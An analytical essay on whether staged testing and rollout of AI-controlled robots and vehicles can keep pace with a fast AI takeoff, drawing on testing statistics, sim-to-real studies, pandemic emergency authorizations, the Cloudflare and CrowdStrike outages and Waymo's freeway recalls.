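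An intermediate-speed takeoff would reduce the delays that depend on skilled work. AI could map a warehouse and configure the robots for it without waiting for an engineer to visit. It could also design robots with fewer scarce parts, as long as there was time to test the new design. Customers would probably shorten their trials as the robots became more profitable.

Limits on construction, machine tools and power supply would ease more slowly. If the takeoff lasted less than a year, most of the robots in use at the end would have been built before it began or in factories that already existed then. Over three years, manufacturers could add millions of humanoids and far more drones. Physical limits therefore constrain deployment most in the shortest takeoffs, which also leave the least time to run a pilot.

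Slow production makes a staged rollout easier, but it isn't one by itself. If a fleet can grow only tenfold a year, the early robots provide evidence before most of the later ones leave the factory. Someone still has to examine that evidence and be able to stop production, and a company that has just spent billions on the factory has a strong reason to keep it running.

The checks on rollout that depend on people's choices would probably last longest for household and hospital robots in peacetime, where the buyer can refuse and the regulator is independent of the seller. They are likely to fail first in weapons production, where a government can exempt its own suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument is no reason to expect a gradual rollout there.

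## Can testing be hurried without losing what it finds?

All four views depend partly on how long a useful trial takes. If AI could cut a six-month stage to two weeks and still find the same faults, rivals would gain little by skipping it, and an emergency would rarely justify doing so. If finding them takes most of the six months, the pressure to cut the stage will grow as AI progress speeds up.

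### What faster thinking can shorten

Suppose a robot maker runs its robots in homes for 100 days and then spends 180 days reviewing the results. Most of the review is reading logs, deciding which incidents matter, writing reports and designing the next trial. Capable AI could do much of this in days, and it could read every log instead of a sample. If it made the review ten times faster, this stage of the rollout would shrink from 280 days to 118, but even an instant review wouldn't shorten the 100 days in homes.

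Some of what happens in those 100 days takes time no matter how clever the analyst is. Robot joints wear out, and people bring wet boots indoors mostly in winter. Parents who watched the robot closely in the first week may leave a toddler alone with it by the tenth. If a cleaning robot's spray slowly damages people's lungs, nobody can detect the illness before it begins.

Extra equipment can speed up some tests. A robot that closes its gripper 200 times a day will close it 365,000 times in five years, and a test rig that closes it every three seconds will reach that number in under two weeks. But the rig won't reveal whether plastic parts turn brittle with age, and no similar rig exists to speed up observing how families use the robot.

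### Harm that shows late

Delayed harm is the hardest to find in a hurry. If harm appears L days after exposure and the fleet doubles every d days, the fleet is 2^(L/d) times larger when the first case appears than it was at the first exposure.

With d = 30 and L = 180, the fleet grows by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. A maker that started with 100 robots has robots in 6,400 homes by the time anyone falls ill. If even a short exposure does the damage, and one household in ten is vulnerable, about 640 households will be harmed even if the maker recalls every robot that day. If the maker had held the fleet at 100, the first case would have appeared just as soon, but only about ten households would have been harmed.

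Holding the fleet constant delays expansion by 180 days. As a compromise, the maker could let the fleet grow slowly. To grow no more than tenfold during the wait, the fleet would have to double no more often than every L/log₂10 days, which is 54 days here. A fast takeoff makes this harder because it shortens the doubling time d but not the wait L. If the fleet doubled every 15 days, it would grow 4,096-fold before the first case. A software update that reaches every robot overnight exposes the whole fleet at once, so the maker would have to keep the update off most robots for the full 180 days.

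A small fleet held for 180 days will still miss a harm that is both slow and rare. By the 3/n rule, ruling out an illness that strikes more than one household in 10,000 takes 30,000 households, each observed for the full wait. The maker also has to guess L. The FDA could draw on long experience when it set the two-month wait for vaccines, but nobody has comparable experience with household robots run by general-purpose AI.

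### When more robots can replace more days

The 3/n rule counts robot-days, so it gives the same result for ten robots over 100 days as for 1,000 robots over one day. The two trials are close to equivalent for a fault that strikes at random and does its damage immediately, such as dropping a pan on someone's foot. A developer in a hurry can then shorten the trial by using more robots. But a one-day trial, even with 100,000 robots, can't detect harm that first appears on the second day.

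Parallel trials also yield less information when every copy shares the same faults. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, m robots whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ with one another give as much information about the average failure rate as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent robots. If ρ is 0.01, 1,000 robots give as much information as 91 independent ones, and a million give as much as slightly under 100. With that many robots, the maker learns more by adding different homes, floors and weather than by adding more robots. Trials run only in June won't reveal a fault in how the software handles the October clock change, even with a thousand robots.

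Some faults appear only when robots share a space. Two delivery robots that each stop to let the other pass may block a corridor, and a pilot with one robot per building would never reveal this. Ten robots in one building can form 45 pairs, while 1,000 can form 499,500, about 11,000 times as many. Running the original ten for longer does not produce the additional pairs.

### The road-safety calculation, ten years on

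In 2016, when Google had 55 self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock published their estimate of the miles that such cars would need to drive. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in the six years to 2015. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has since reported driving over 4 million miles a week. The last column below applies Waymo's pace to Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures.

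| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed | 100 cars, nonstop | At 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate no worse than human drivers' | 3.9 million | 2 months | 1 week |
| Death rate no worse than human drivers' | 275 million | 12.5 years | 16 months |
| Death rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
| Death rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 500 years | Over 50 years |

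The first two rows assume that the cars cover the whole distance without an injury or death. The distance in the third row is so long because measuring a rate precisely requires observing failures. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' fatality rate.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than enough to measure its rate of injury crashes. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. They had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, 55 fewer than human drivers would have had. These are the company's own calculations, but they use crash reports that federal rules require, and outsiders can download the data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less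 often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police.

Waymo does not yet compare deaths, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Driving many cars at once has cut a 12-year test to about 16 months, but only by putting the cars into paid service, so most of the evidence came from the rollout itself. Kalra and Paddock had foreseen something like this. They suggested that pilot programs might be an essential step before widespread use, with developers, insurers, governments and consumers sharing the liability. They also wanted rules that regulators could revise as the results came in.

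Waymo's record is of limited use to a developer in a fast takeoff for two reasons. Its cities get very little snow, so another 271 million miles there would not test the cars in a blizzard. The total also combines many versions of the software, because splitting it by version would leave too little data for each. At 4 million miles a week, a version in service for a month covers about 17 million miles. If nobody dies, the version's death rate could still be as high as 16 times that of human drivers, by the 3/n rule. A developer that replaces its AI every month can therefore gather plenty of evidence about how often each version injures people, but not enough about how often it kills them.

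Developers start with some knowledge of a system's safety, though. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety specialists, a researcher who has reworked the RAND problem argues that developers should ask how much safe driving adds to the confidence they already had. Suppose a new version is either ten times safer than human drivers or ten times more deadly. After 17 million miles without a death, a developer who began 90% confident that it is safer can be about 98% confident, while one who began at 50% reaches only 86%. In a fast takeoff, each new system would resemble its predecessor less, so developers would tend to start with less confidence and need more miles.

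### What simulation gets right

Developers can run thousands of simulated robots at once, so simulation is the most obvious substitute for slow trials. Recent studies suggest that it is good for finding the best of several robot control systems. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, built a detailed simulated copy of a cheap robot arm and its surroundings. Five control systems, none trained on real data from that setup, then attempted the same 45 tasks in simulation and on the physical arm. The tasks included putting one object between two others.

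The simulation ranked all five systems in the right order, but it overstated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. One system succeeded in 56% of the simulated tasks and 24% of the real ones. This was partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm could easily knock it out of place.

Other simulators understate success. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low, but simulation still ranked three control systems correctly on two tasks. The larger comparisons also support using simulation to rank systems. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated scores and the results of 752 real picking trials. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a neural network as the simulator, reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard of eight systems, using only 100 hours of computing on a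 high-end chip.

A ranking helps decide which robot to put into a pilot. The gate at the end of the pilot requires an absolute figure, because the better of two robots may still hurt too many people. If a simulator's ordinary success rates are off by 9 to 31 points, there is little reason to trust its estimate for an accident that should happen once in a million days.

### What simulation misses

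The most worrying error in a safety test is a simulated success that hides a real failure. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) looked for this error in tests of a small rover that steers by camera. They searched for patterns of visual noise that would make the rover leave its track, then tried 60 of them on the real rover. They also ran each of the 60 twice in simulation, which gave 120 comparisons.

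| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on it | 28 | 31 |

The real rover failed in 95% of the comparisons where the simulated one failed, and in 47% of those where the simulated one was safe. The second figure would be lower in ordinary driving, since the test patterns were meant to cause trouble. The real track also had tighter turns, which may explain some of the failures the simulation missed. Still, a developer can be much more confident in rejecting a system that fails in simulation than in approving one that passes.

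A robot can also complete its task in a dangerous way. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) gives the example of a robot that still places objects accurately after moving from simulation to hardware, but presses harder than its safety limit allows. *Physical AI* (2026) describes simulators that count a part as correctly inserted because it reached the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture. In *RoboDojo* (2026), trials on real robots exposed jerky movements and unsafe behaviour that success scores had not captured. Simulators built from neural networks may also overestimate success. Hickok cites research showing that they often predict success in cases that researchers had verified as failures.

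Traffic simulations built from human drivers' crashes have a different gap, because they cannot cover new kinds of crash that only a self-driving car would cause. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence of how the software handles mistakes people make.

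Researchers can correct a simulator's bias by running some of the same trials in reality. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers should check a simulator this way, however realistic it looks. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) present a method for making the correction in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They average the results of many simulated trials, then add the average difference between real and simulated results in the trials run both ways. If the simulator gives an 84% success rate and the real robot does 20 percentage points worse in those paired trials, the corrected estimate is 64%. The method also gives a margin of error that remains valid even when the simulator is poor.

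Using a simulator reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25% in the paper's experiments, but the paper also describes a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to save any. That reduction is useful but far too small to keep up with AI progress at ten times today's pace.

### AI that designs and runs the tests

Automation can also make each real trial more informative. Sohail and colleagues focused their search on the parts of the image that most influenced the rover's steering. In simulation, a median of 70% of the resulting patterns made the rover fail, compared with 54% for an unguided search. A typical search took 1.6 hours on a laptop. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), software chooses the next trial on a physical robot, varying the camera angle, table height and object position, with a limit of 100 trials.

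AI can also do some of the physical work. Badithela and colleagues describe AutoEval, a system in which robot models reset the scene after each trial and judge whether it succeeded. Hickok had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol operate the real arm by writing code and handing the grasping to a specialised model. It completed 29 of the 45 tasks, more than any other system. But its median attempt took 197 seconds, compared with 38 for the specialised model alone, partly because the arm stood still while the language model was working. A system that fails at about a third of simple tabletop tasks could not yet run a robotics laboratory unattended, though later models may do much better.

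Better test design should help most with frequent faults and with rare faults whose triggers testers can imagine and stage. It helps less with faults nobody foresaw. If 100 randomly chosen trials all pass, they rule out only failure rates above about 3%, and no set of trials can reveal a harm that begins after the last trial ends.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

How much a hurried stage misses depends on how many dangerous faults take a long time to appear. Investigators could estimate that number from serious failures of vehicles, robots, medicines and industrial plants already in public use. For each failure, they would record how long the harm took to appear and whether an earlier stage, run properly, could have caught it.

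Testers deciding how long a trial must run would have to measure the delay from the exposure that caused the harm, because a late discovery may only mean that the fault is rare. The Boeing 737 MAX flew for 17 months before its first crash, but once a sensor had failed, its software brought the plane down within minutes. More test flights with deliberately faulty sensors could have exposed the software fault without a longer trial. But a trial would have to run for at least 17 months to detect a lung disease that takes that long to develop.

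If nearly all the failures that a stage could have caught appeared within days of exposure, developers could replace long trials with short ones that are large and varied, and let AI do the analysis. Such a finding would strongly support the view that stages can overlap without losing evidence. If a substantial share of failures took months to appear, a developer in a fast takeoff would have to choose between waiting and deploying without that evidence. Investigators should also weigh each failure by the harm it did, since one slow-to-appear fault across a whole fleet could injure more people than hundreds of separate accidents.

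## Do emergency exceptions stay exceptional?

When an emergency cannot wait for a test and nobody can shorten the test, institutions often open a faster route beside the normal one. Drug regulators grant emergency authorizations, and software companies keep special channels for urgent changes. If people use these routes only in emergencies, the stages remain in place for everything else. But because the routes are convenient, people may start using them for changes that could have waited.

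### Seventy-nine days of hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria drug that doctors also prescribe for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. On 19 March 2020 President Trump said it could be a "game changer" against COVID-19, and two days later he called for its immediate use. American prescriptions rose by nearly 2,000% that month, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis.

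On 28 March BARDA, the federal agency that funds emergency medicines, asked the FDA for an EUA for hydroxychloroquine and its close relative chloroquine. The FDA granted it the same day, for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. The evidence that the FDA (2020) later listed in a memorandum was thin. The drugs had acted against the virus in the laboratory. A brief Chinese report on 100 patients said they improved more than an unspecified control group. In a French study, 20 patients had less virus after six days than a non-randomized comparison group. But both drugs had long safety records in their approved uses.

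People involved disagree about how much politics drove the decision. Rick Bright, who ran BARDA at the time, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that the administration had moved him to a lesser job for resisting widespread use of the drug. He claimed that officials wanted to "flood" hot spots in New York and New Jersey with it (AP, 2020). Other health officials replied that Bright had signed off on the request himself, according to a press round-up by KFF Health News. The subcommittee found that on the morning of 28 March the television host Mehmet Oz emailed the White House coronavirus coordinator about the French study, and that the coordinator forwarded the email within the hour to the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, adding "We should talk." The timing suggests pressure, but doctors were already prescribing the drug widely and the FDA might have authorized it anyway.

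The clearest evidence on whether hydroxychloroquine worked came from RECOVERY, a British trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to treatments. Of the 1,542 patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine, 25.7% died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 who received usual care alone. That difference could have been chance, but the results ruled out a worthwhile reduction in deaths. The investigators closed that part of the trial on 5 June, and the FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June.

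By then FDA reviewers had also rechecked the laboratory studies behind the authorization. They calculated that the authorized doses would leave too little free drug in the lungs to act on the virus, and that a dose large enough to do so would be too toxic. This check required no new patients, but the reviewers did not submit it until 15 May, seven weeks after the drug's release.

Doctors learned very little from using the drug under the EUA. By late May the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million week-long courses. Doctors were supposed to report what happened to each patient they treated, but BARDA had received reports on only 1,763. Almost a third of those patients had died, and without a comparison group nobody could tell whether the drug had helped, harmed or done nothing. Researchers could answer that question in RECOVERY, with slightly fewer treated patients, because it had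 a proper control group.

Wide use also made better studies harder to run. The FDA acknowledged that when it issued the EUA, demand from doctors was already making it hard to keep enough of the drug for trials. Lurie, who heads the consumer group CSPI, argued in *Emergency use authorization for hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 should never have been issued* that promising treatments went unstudied as researchers around the world turned to hydroxychloroquine. Lurie did not estimate how many treatments were affected.

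### Tests without review, plasma without a control group

Antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, reached the public by an even faster route. Under an FDA policy of 16 March 2020, a company could sell a test once it had done its own validation and notified the agency. Fierce Biotech reported that 37 manufacturers had done so within two weeks and 164 by the end of April.

*Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich et al., 2021) reports that the city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on antibody tests with an advertised specificity of 97%. At that specificity, 97 of every 100 people who had never had the virus should test negative. The true figure was close to 20%, so about 80 of every 100 uninfected people would have tested positive. Many people thought a positive result meant they were immune, and some may have taken risks because of it.

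The exemption mainly helped companies with inaccurate tests, because a review would have kept those tests off the market but delayed accurate ones by only a few weeks.

On 4 May the FDA set minimum accuracy standards and gave manufacturers ten days to submit their data. The National Cancer Institute began checking tests independently. The FDA eventually barred 240 tests from distribution, by West and colleagues' count, but did not recall those already sold. In August, however, the health department ended the FDA's advance review of tests that laboratories develop themselves. Two senior FDA officials said that, with hindsight, they would not have let anyone sell the tests without review, as the March policy did (Oakes, 2021, *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps*).

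Plasma from recovered COVID-19 patients was a more plausible treatment than hydroxychloroquine, since it might contain useful antibodies. Hahn told the subcommittee that the FDA had struggled to persuade academic researchers to run randomised trials of it. In April 2020 the agency instead started a programme with the Mayo Clinic that gave patients plasma and recorded the results, with no untreated group for comparison. In Britain, RECOVERY randomly assigned patients to plasma during the same emergency.

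By August, officials at the National Institutes of Health thought the evidence for plasma was too weak for an emergency use authorization. On 22 August, Trump accused the FDA of deliberately delaying treatments until after the election. The agency authorized plasma the next day, which was the day before the Republican convention. The timing may not have been entirely political, because the head of the FDA's vaccine centre had already expected the final analysis that weekend.

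At the press conference Hahn overstated the benefit of plasma, saying it would have saved 35 of every 100 sick people. The 35% was a relative reduction in deaths in a selected group of patients: those under 80 who were not on a ventilator and received plasma within three days of diagnosis. Within that group, patients given plasma rich in antibodies were compared with patients given weaker plasma. If ten in 100 would have died after weaker plasma, a 35% reduction would save three or four of them. Since everyone in the comparison had received plasma, it could not show that plasma was better than no plasma. Hahn apologised the next day.

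### Cloudflare's second change

Software companies have less formal exceptions. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. Its engineers release new software in stages, but until recently they could change the software's settings everywhere at once. One such change caused an outage on 5 December 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025).

That week the industry had learned of a critical flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall could protect customers by inspecting incoming requests, but it held at most 128 kilobytes of each request in memory. Engineers began raising the limit to one megabyte to protect as many sites as possible. They made the change gradually, even though attackers might exploit the flaw at any time.

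During the rollout they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger limit. The tool did not affect customers' traffic and nobody needed it just then, so they turned it off through the settings system, which sent changes to every server within seconds rather than in stages.

Cloudflare had often used the same off switch on malfunctioning rules, but never on a rule that ran other rules. The software skipped the rule, then failed when it tried to read the results the rule would have produced. The bug had been in the older version of Cloudflare's software for years.

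The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had spread across the network by 08:48. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic began returning errors. Automated alerts prompted engineers to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic had recovered a minute later, 25 minutes after the outage began.

Testing the change on 1% of the servers first would probably have broken only about 0.3% of the traffic. The alerts took three minutes, so this test would have delayed the React fix very little. The engineers skipped the stages for this change, which looked harmless, although they had been careful with the one that looked dangerous.

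### CrowdStrike's crash

The security company CrowdStrike also had a faster channel for urgent changes. It sent threat information to the computers of its roughly 29,000 customers as "Rapid Response Content", which Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update* describes as a way to respond to new threats "at operational speed". These updates had not gone through the same internal tests and reviews as the company's software, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

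On 19 July 2024 a CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers. It made CrowdStrike's program read memory outside the area it was allowed to use, an error the program could not recover from. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July. Cloudflare had recovered from its own outage in minutes because its servers still accepted commands. Many of the crashed Windows computers could not stay on long enough to download a repair, so people had to fix them by hand.

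CrowdStrike (2024) described the update as part of regular operations, intended to collect data on possible new attack techniques. It was not a response to an attack in progress. Both companies were sending ordinary changes through channels whose speed made sense in an emergency.

### What the companies changed

Within a week of the crash, CrowdStrike promised to send its urgent content to a canary group first and then to other customers in stages. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that by 6 August the company had added deployment layers, acceptance checks, and automated tests for all existing templates behind this content.

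On 18 November 2025, less than three weeks before the React incident, an automatic update to Cloudflare's bot detection system reached the whole network at once and disrupted traffic for over two hours. The company began work on releasing settings changes in stages, but had not finished when the December outage came. After this second outage, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan, "Fail Small", to put settings changes through the same gates as new software. Cloudflare had regarded instant changes across the network as a feature, but now concluded that they were "rarely necessary".

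The plan itself caused an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an attempt to automate a risky manual task, removing internet addresses that customers no longer wanted to run through Cloudflare. Because of a bug, the new program requested a list of all customer-owned addresses running through Cloudflare, not just those awaiting removal, and began deleting them.

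In 50 minutes the program withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks of addresses before an engineer stopped it. At that pace it would have withdrawn the rest in under two and a half hours. Working through the list gradually limited the damage, but no gate required anyone to check the first deletions before the program continued. Engineers restored the last addresses more than five hours after the deletions began, partly because the plan's quick rollback system was not yet in service.

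Cloudflare finished the plan in April 2026. Its *Code Orange* (2026) reports that "in most cases" internal changes to settings now spread gradually and reverse automatically if something goes wrong. A server that receives settings it cannot read will keep the old ones where possible. More than 200 staff practised emergency repairs in a drill on 7 April.

Staged releases have not made Cloudflare slow. One of its systems went through more than 50 deployments in a week, each starting with customers on the free plan and often overlapping with the next. Cloudflare believes the new arrangements would have prevented both global outages. But its phrase "in most cases" implies that some changes still go out instantly, and it gives no figure for how many.

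### Why the hasty change travels furthest

Urgency tends to remove two protections at once. Engineers have a reason to test a fix less and, if the threat affects every customer, to send the fix to all of them immediately. Suppose skipping the tests raises the chance of a serious fault from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and skipping the canary raises the share of customers exposed from 1% to 100%. The expected damage is then 1,000 times higher.

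Familiarity makes this worse, because once a shortcut has worked a few times, people start using it for less urgent things. Cloudflare's engineers were following a standard procedure in December, but nobody had tried the off switch on that one type of rule, so its earlier successes were no evidence that it would work there.

The outages do not show how often urgent changes fail, because nobody publishes investigations of the ones that succeed. A fast channel may prevent far more harm than it causes. But neither company needed an instant channel for the change that caused its outage.

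### An urgent update for 100,000 vehicles

A company that operates robots or vehicles will sometimes have good reason to hurry. Suppose attackers have learned to hijack its 100,000 delivery vehicles and are hijacking ten an hour. Engineers have a patch that would stop them, but there is a 1% chance that it has a hidden fault that would make one vehicle in 20 crash soon after installation. If the company patches every vehicle at once, the expected number of crashes is 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 50. If it starts with a canary group of 1,000 vehicles and any fault would show up there, the expected number is 0.5.

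Each hour of waiting allows about ten more hijackings. If a hijacking does as much harm as a crash, the canary is worth running as long as it takes less than five hours. If the attackers took 100 vehicles an hour, the limit would be half an hour. A fault like Cloudflare's, which showed within minutes, would appear in time either way. An emergency is therefore a reason to shorten the canary, but seldom to drop it.

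The case for speed is stronger if attackers can obtain a patched vehicle, because the patch may reveal the flaw and how to exploit it in unpatched vehicles. It is also stronger if the likely faults are slow to appear. A one-hour canary on a dry afternoon will not reveal a braking fault that occurs only in rain, so waiting for the canary to finish gains little.

The company could reserve its instant channel for stop commands, but these can also be dangerous, even if a stationary vehicle seems safe. The Cloudflare outage began with an off switch, and a command that stopped all 100,000 vehicles at once might leave some on railway crossings or in the way of ambulances. A stop command therefore needs its own trials, in as many situations as the company can arrange, well before anyone has to use it.

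CrowdStrike's crash suggests that each vehicle should also store its last working software and be able to return to it without a network connection. The company could then recover from a bad update much faster than if every vehicle that couldn't start needed a mechanic's visit, since 100,000 visits would take weeks.

### Why some exceptions ended

The FDA reversed its antibody-test policy after seven weeks and its hydroxychloroquine authorization after eleven. Both exceptions were mistakes, but neither became permanent.

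The United States ended its emergency exception for hydroxychloroquine mainly because a proper trial had kept running, and much of the evidence came from Britain. Britain's RECOVERY trial had enrolled more than 11,000 patients across all its treatments by June, while the main American trial in hospital patients was aiming for 510 and had not finished. In an AI race, a country could not count on getting such evidence from a rival, which might keep its trial results secret or have skipped the same stage.

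Ending the exception also required someone who could refuse to restore it. BARDA, which had requested the authorization, asked the FDA to revoke it. Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, then campaigned to bring it back. The subcommittee found that one of his aides drafted a new request and arranged for a Detroit hospital group to submit it without mentioning the White House. Hahn considered some of Navarro's pressure inappropriate, and the FDA refused the request in August. Navarro rejected the findings as partisan and maintained that the drug was safe and effective, WISH-TV's *Panel* reported.

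Expiry dates mattered less than one might expect. An EUA ends with the emergency declaration behind it, but the FDA revoked this one long before that. The antibody-test policy originally let companies sell tests for "a reasonable period of time" while they prepared an application, and many relied on it. The ten-day deadline was more useful than an expiry date because it required companies to produce evidence. A fixed end date would help most where regulators are weak or distracted, because the exception would end unless somebody made the case for extending it.

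These exceptions were also fairly easy to end. Hospitals could stop prescribing hydroxychloroquine immediately, and few depended on it. Even so, patients already taking it under the authorization could finish their treatment, and doctors could still prescribe the ordinary version for COVID-19. It would be much harder for a city to give up robots that had replaced its delivery drivers, or for a power company to give up an AI controller that had replaced its operators. The longer an emergency deployment lasts, the more people will have arranged their work around it, and the more evidence a regulator will want before stopping it.

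### How to tell whether exceptions spread

The cases above all went wrong badly enough to attract investigators, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. A better test would follow every use of a fast route, including those that caused no trouble.

For medicines, researchers could check how many manufacturers with emergency authorizations from the pandemic later produced the evidence for ordinary approval. If most did, the authorizations mainly postponed that evidence, but if many products stayed on the market without it, emergency use became a way to skip stages.

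Each month, software companies could publish the share of changes that bypass their rollout stages, along with the fault rates for staged and unstaged changes. A brief rise during a security crisis would be no cause for concern, but if the share settled higher after each crisis, bypassing the stages would gradually be becoming routine. Cloudflare could provide an early answer the next time a flaw as serious as React's appears, by reporting how many changes its engineers sent to every server at once and how many of those were part of the fix.

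## Do companies keep their stages when a rival is close?

Cloudflare and CrowdStrike sent changes to everyone at once because it was convenient, not because they were racing a competitor. The racing models predict that competition gives companies a stronger reason to skip stages than convenience does. Robotaxis are the closest real test, since several companies are using AI to drive heavy vehicles on public streets while competing for the same passengers.

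### Waymo's road to the freeway

Waymo grew slowly for most of its history. Google started the project in 2009 and tested its cars with a safety driver at the wheel who could take over. California allowed the company to test without one in autumn 2018 (Billington, *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*, 2018). More than four years later, Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a driver and reported two collisions in that distance that a human driver would normally have reported to the police.

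Expansion then sped up. The approval dates in the table come from *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, a letter by a California official, Huneycutt (2026). The early ride counts come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Most of the fleet sizes come from recall notices, which give only a rough count.

| Date | Step | Size of the service |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | California approves paid driverless rides in San Francisco | 10,000 rides a week (May) |
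| March 2024 to May 2025 | California adds parts of Los Angeles, then San José | 250,000 rides a week (April 2025) |
| November 2025 | Waymo opens freeways to riders in three metropolitan areas | About 3,000 cars |
| May 2026 | Freeway rides reach Miami, then stop everywhere | About 3,900 cars, 500,000 rides a week |
| August 2026 | California approves a larger area, including San Diego | About 4,000 cars (September) |
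| November 2026 | Freeway rides stop again | About 4,500 cars |

Waymo staged the move to freeways too. It had been testing on California freeways since at least August 2024, according to UA.News' *California bans Waymo from freeway trips* (2026). It began taking passengers on them about fifteen months later. The first riders were volunteers who had signed up to try new features, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. At the launch, Waymo engineering director Pierre Kreitmann said construction and police activity are among the things that differ on freeways, and that the team had made sure the cars could handle such cases. The safety researcher Philip Koopman warned that low-speed miles do not necessarily predict what happens at high speed.

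The company had commercial reasons to continue. It wanted to double its paid rides to a million a week by the end of 2026, and the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) described freeways and airports as important to that growth. State senator Dave Cortese told Baron that Waymo was taking a tremendous risk by trying to scale as fast as it could.

### Thirteen incursions in the spring

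On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a sign closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had made changes that were supposed to keep its cars out of such zones. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The committee halted driverless freeway trips the following day. Waymo gave this chronology in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

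On 8 June Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars. It attributed the incursions to software that failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo owns every car, so it could install new software on all of them between 16 and 29 June. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Riders followed on 29 July, first in Phoenix and then in other cities. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reported that the company would watch the gradual return closely.

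That looks like a working rollout. The company found a fault and stopped in May, without a regulator's order and before anyone was hurt. It repaired the software, apparently drove for a month without public passengers, and then started again in one city.

Koopman is less impressed, pointing out in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the April restrictions were already a fix, and that seven cars entered construction zones in one day after Waymo imposed them. Fixes for two other faults had also failed. For example, Waymo excluded some flood-prone roads from its service on 20 April, the day a car drove into standing water. A month later it had to suspend service in Atlanta after floodwater trapped one of its cars, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

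The other fault was failing to stop for school buses that were letting children on or off, which Waymo said it had repaired by 17 November 2025. A week later a federal official asked whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up times, as the Austin school district had requested after 19 violations (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district counted a twentieth after the repair, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked.

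In each case, Waymo kept its cars in service, relying on a repair that proved inadequate. Its gate for repaired faults was weaker than its gates for new cities and new kinds of road. Koopman also notes that all three recalls followed prominent news stories, but concedes that this doesn't prove the stories caused them.

### November, and who stopped whom

In August Waymo expanded its California service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego, and in September it began freeway rides in Austin. California's utilities commission had approved the expansion there on 14 August, but it reviewed only Waymo's plans for looking after passengers. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was responsible for judging whether the cars could drive safely there, and had concluded the previous November, before any of the incursions, that they could.

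Then the construction-zone fault returned. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that a later recall notice lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

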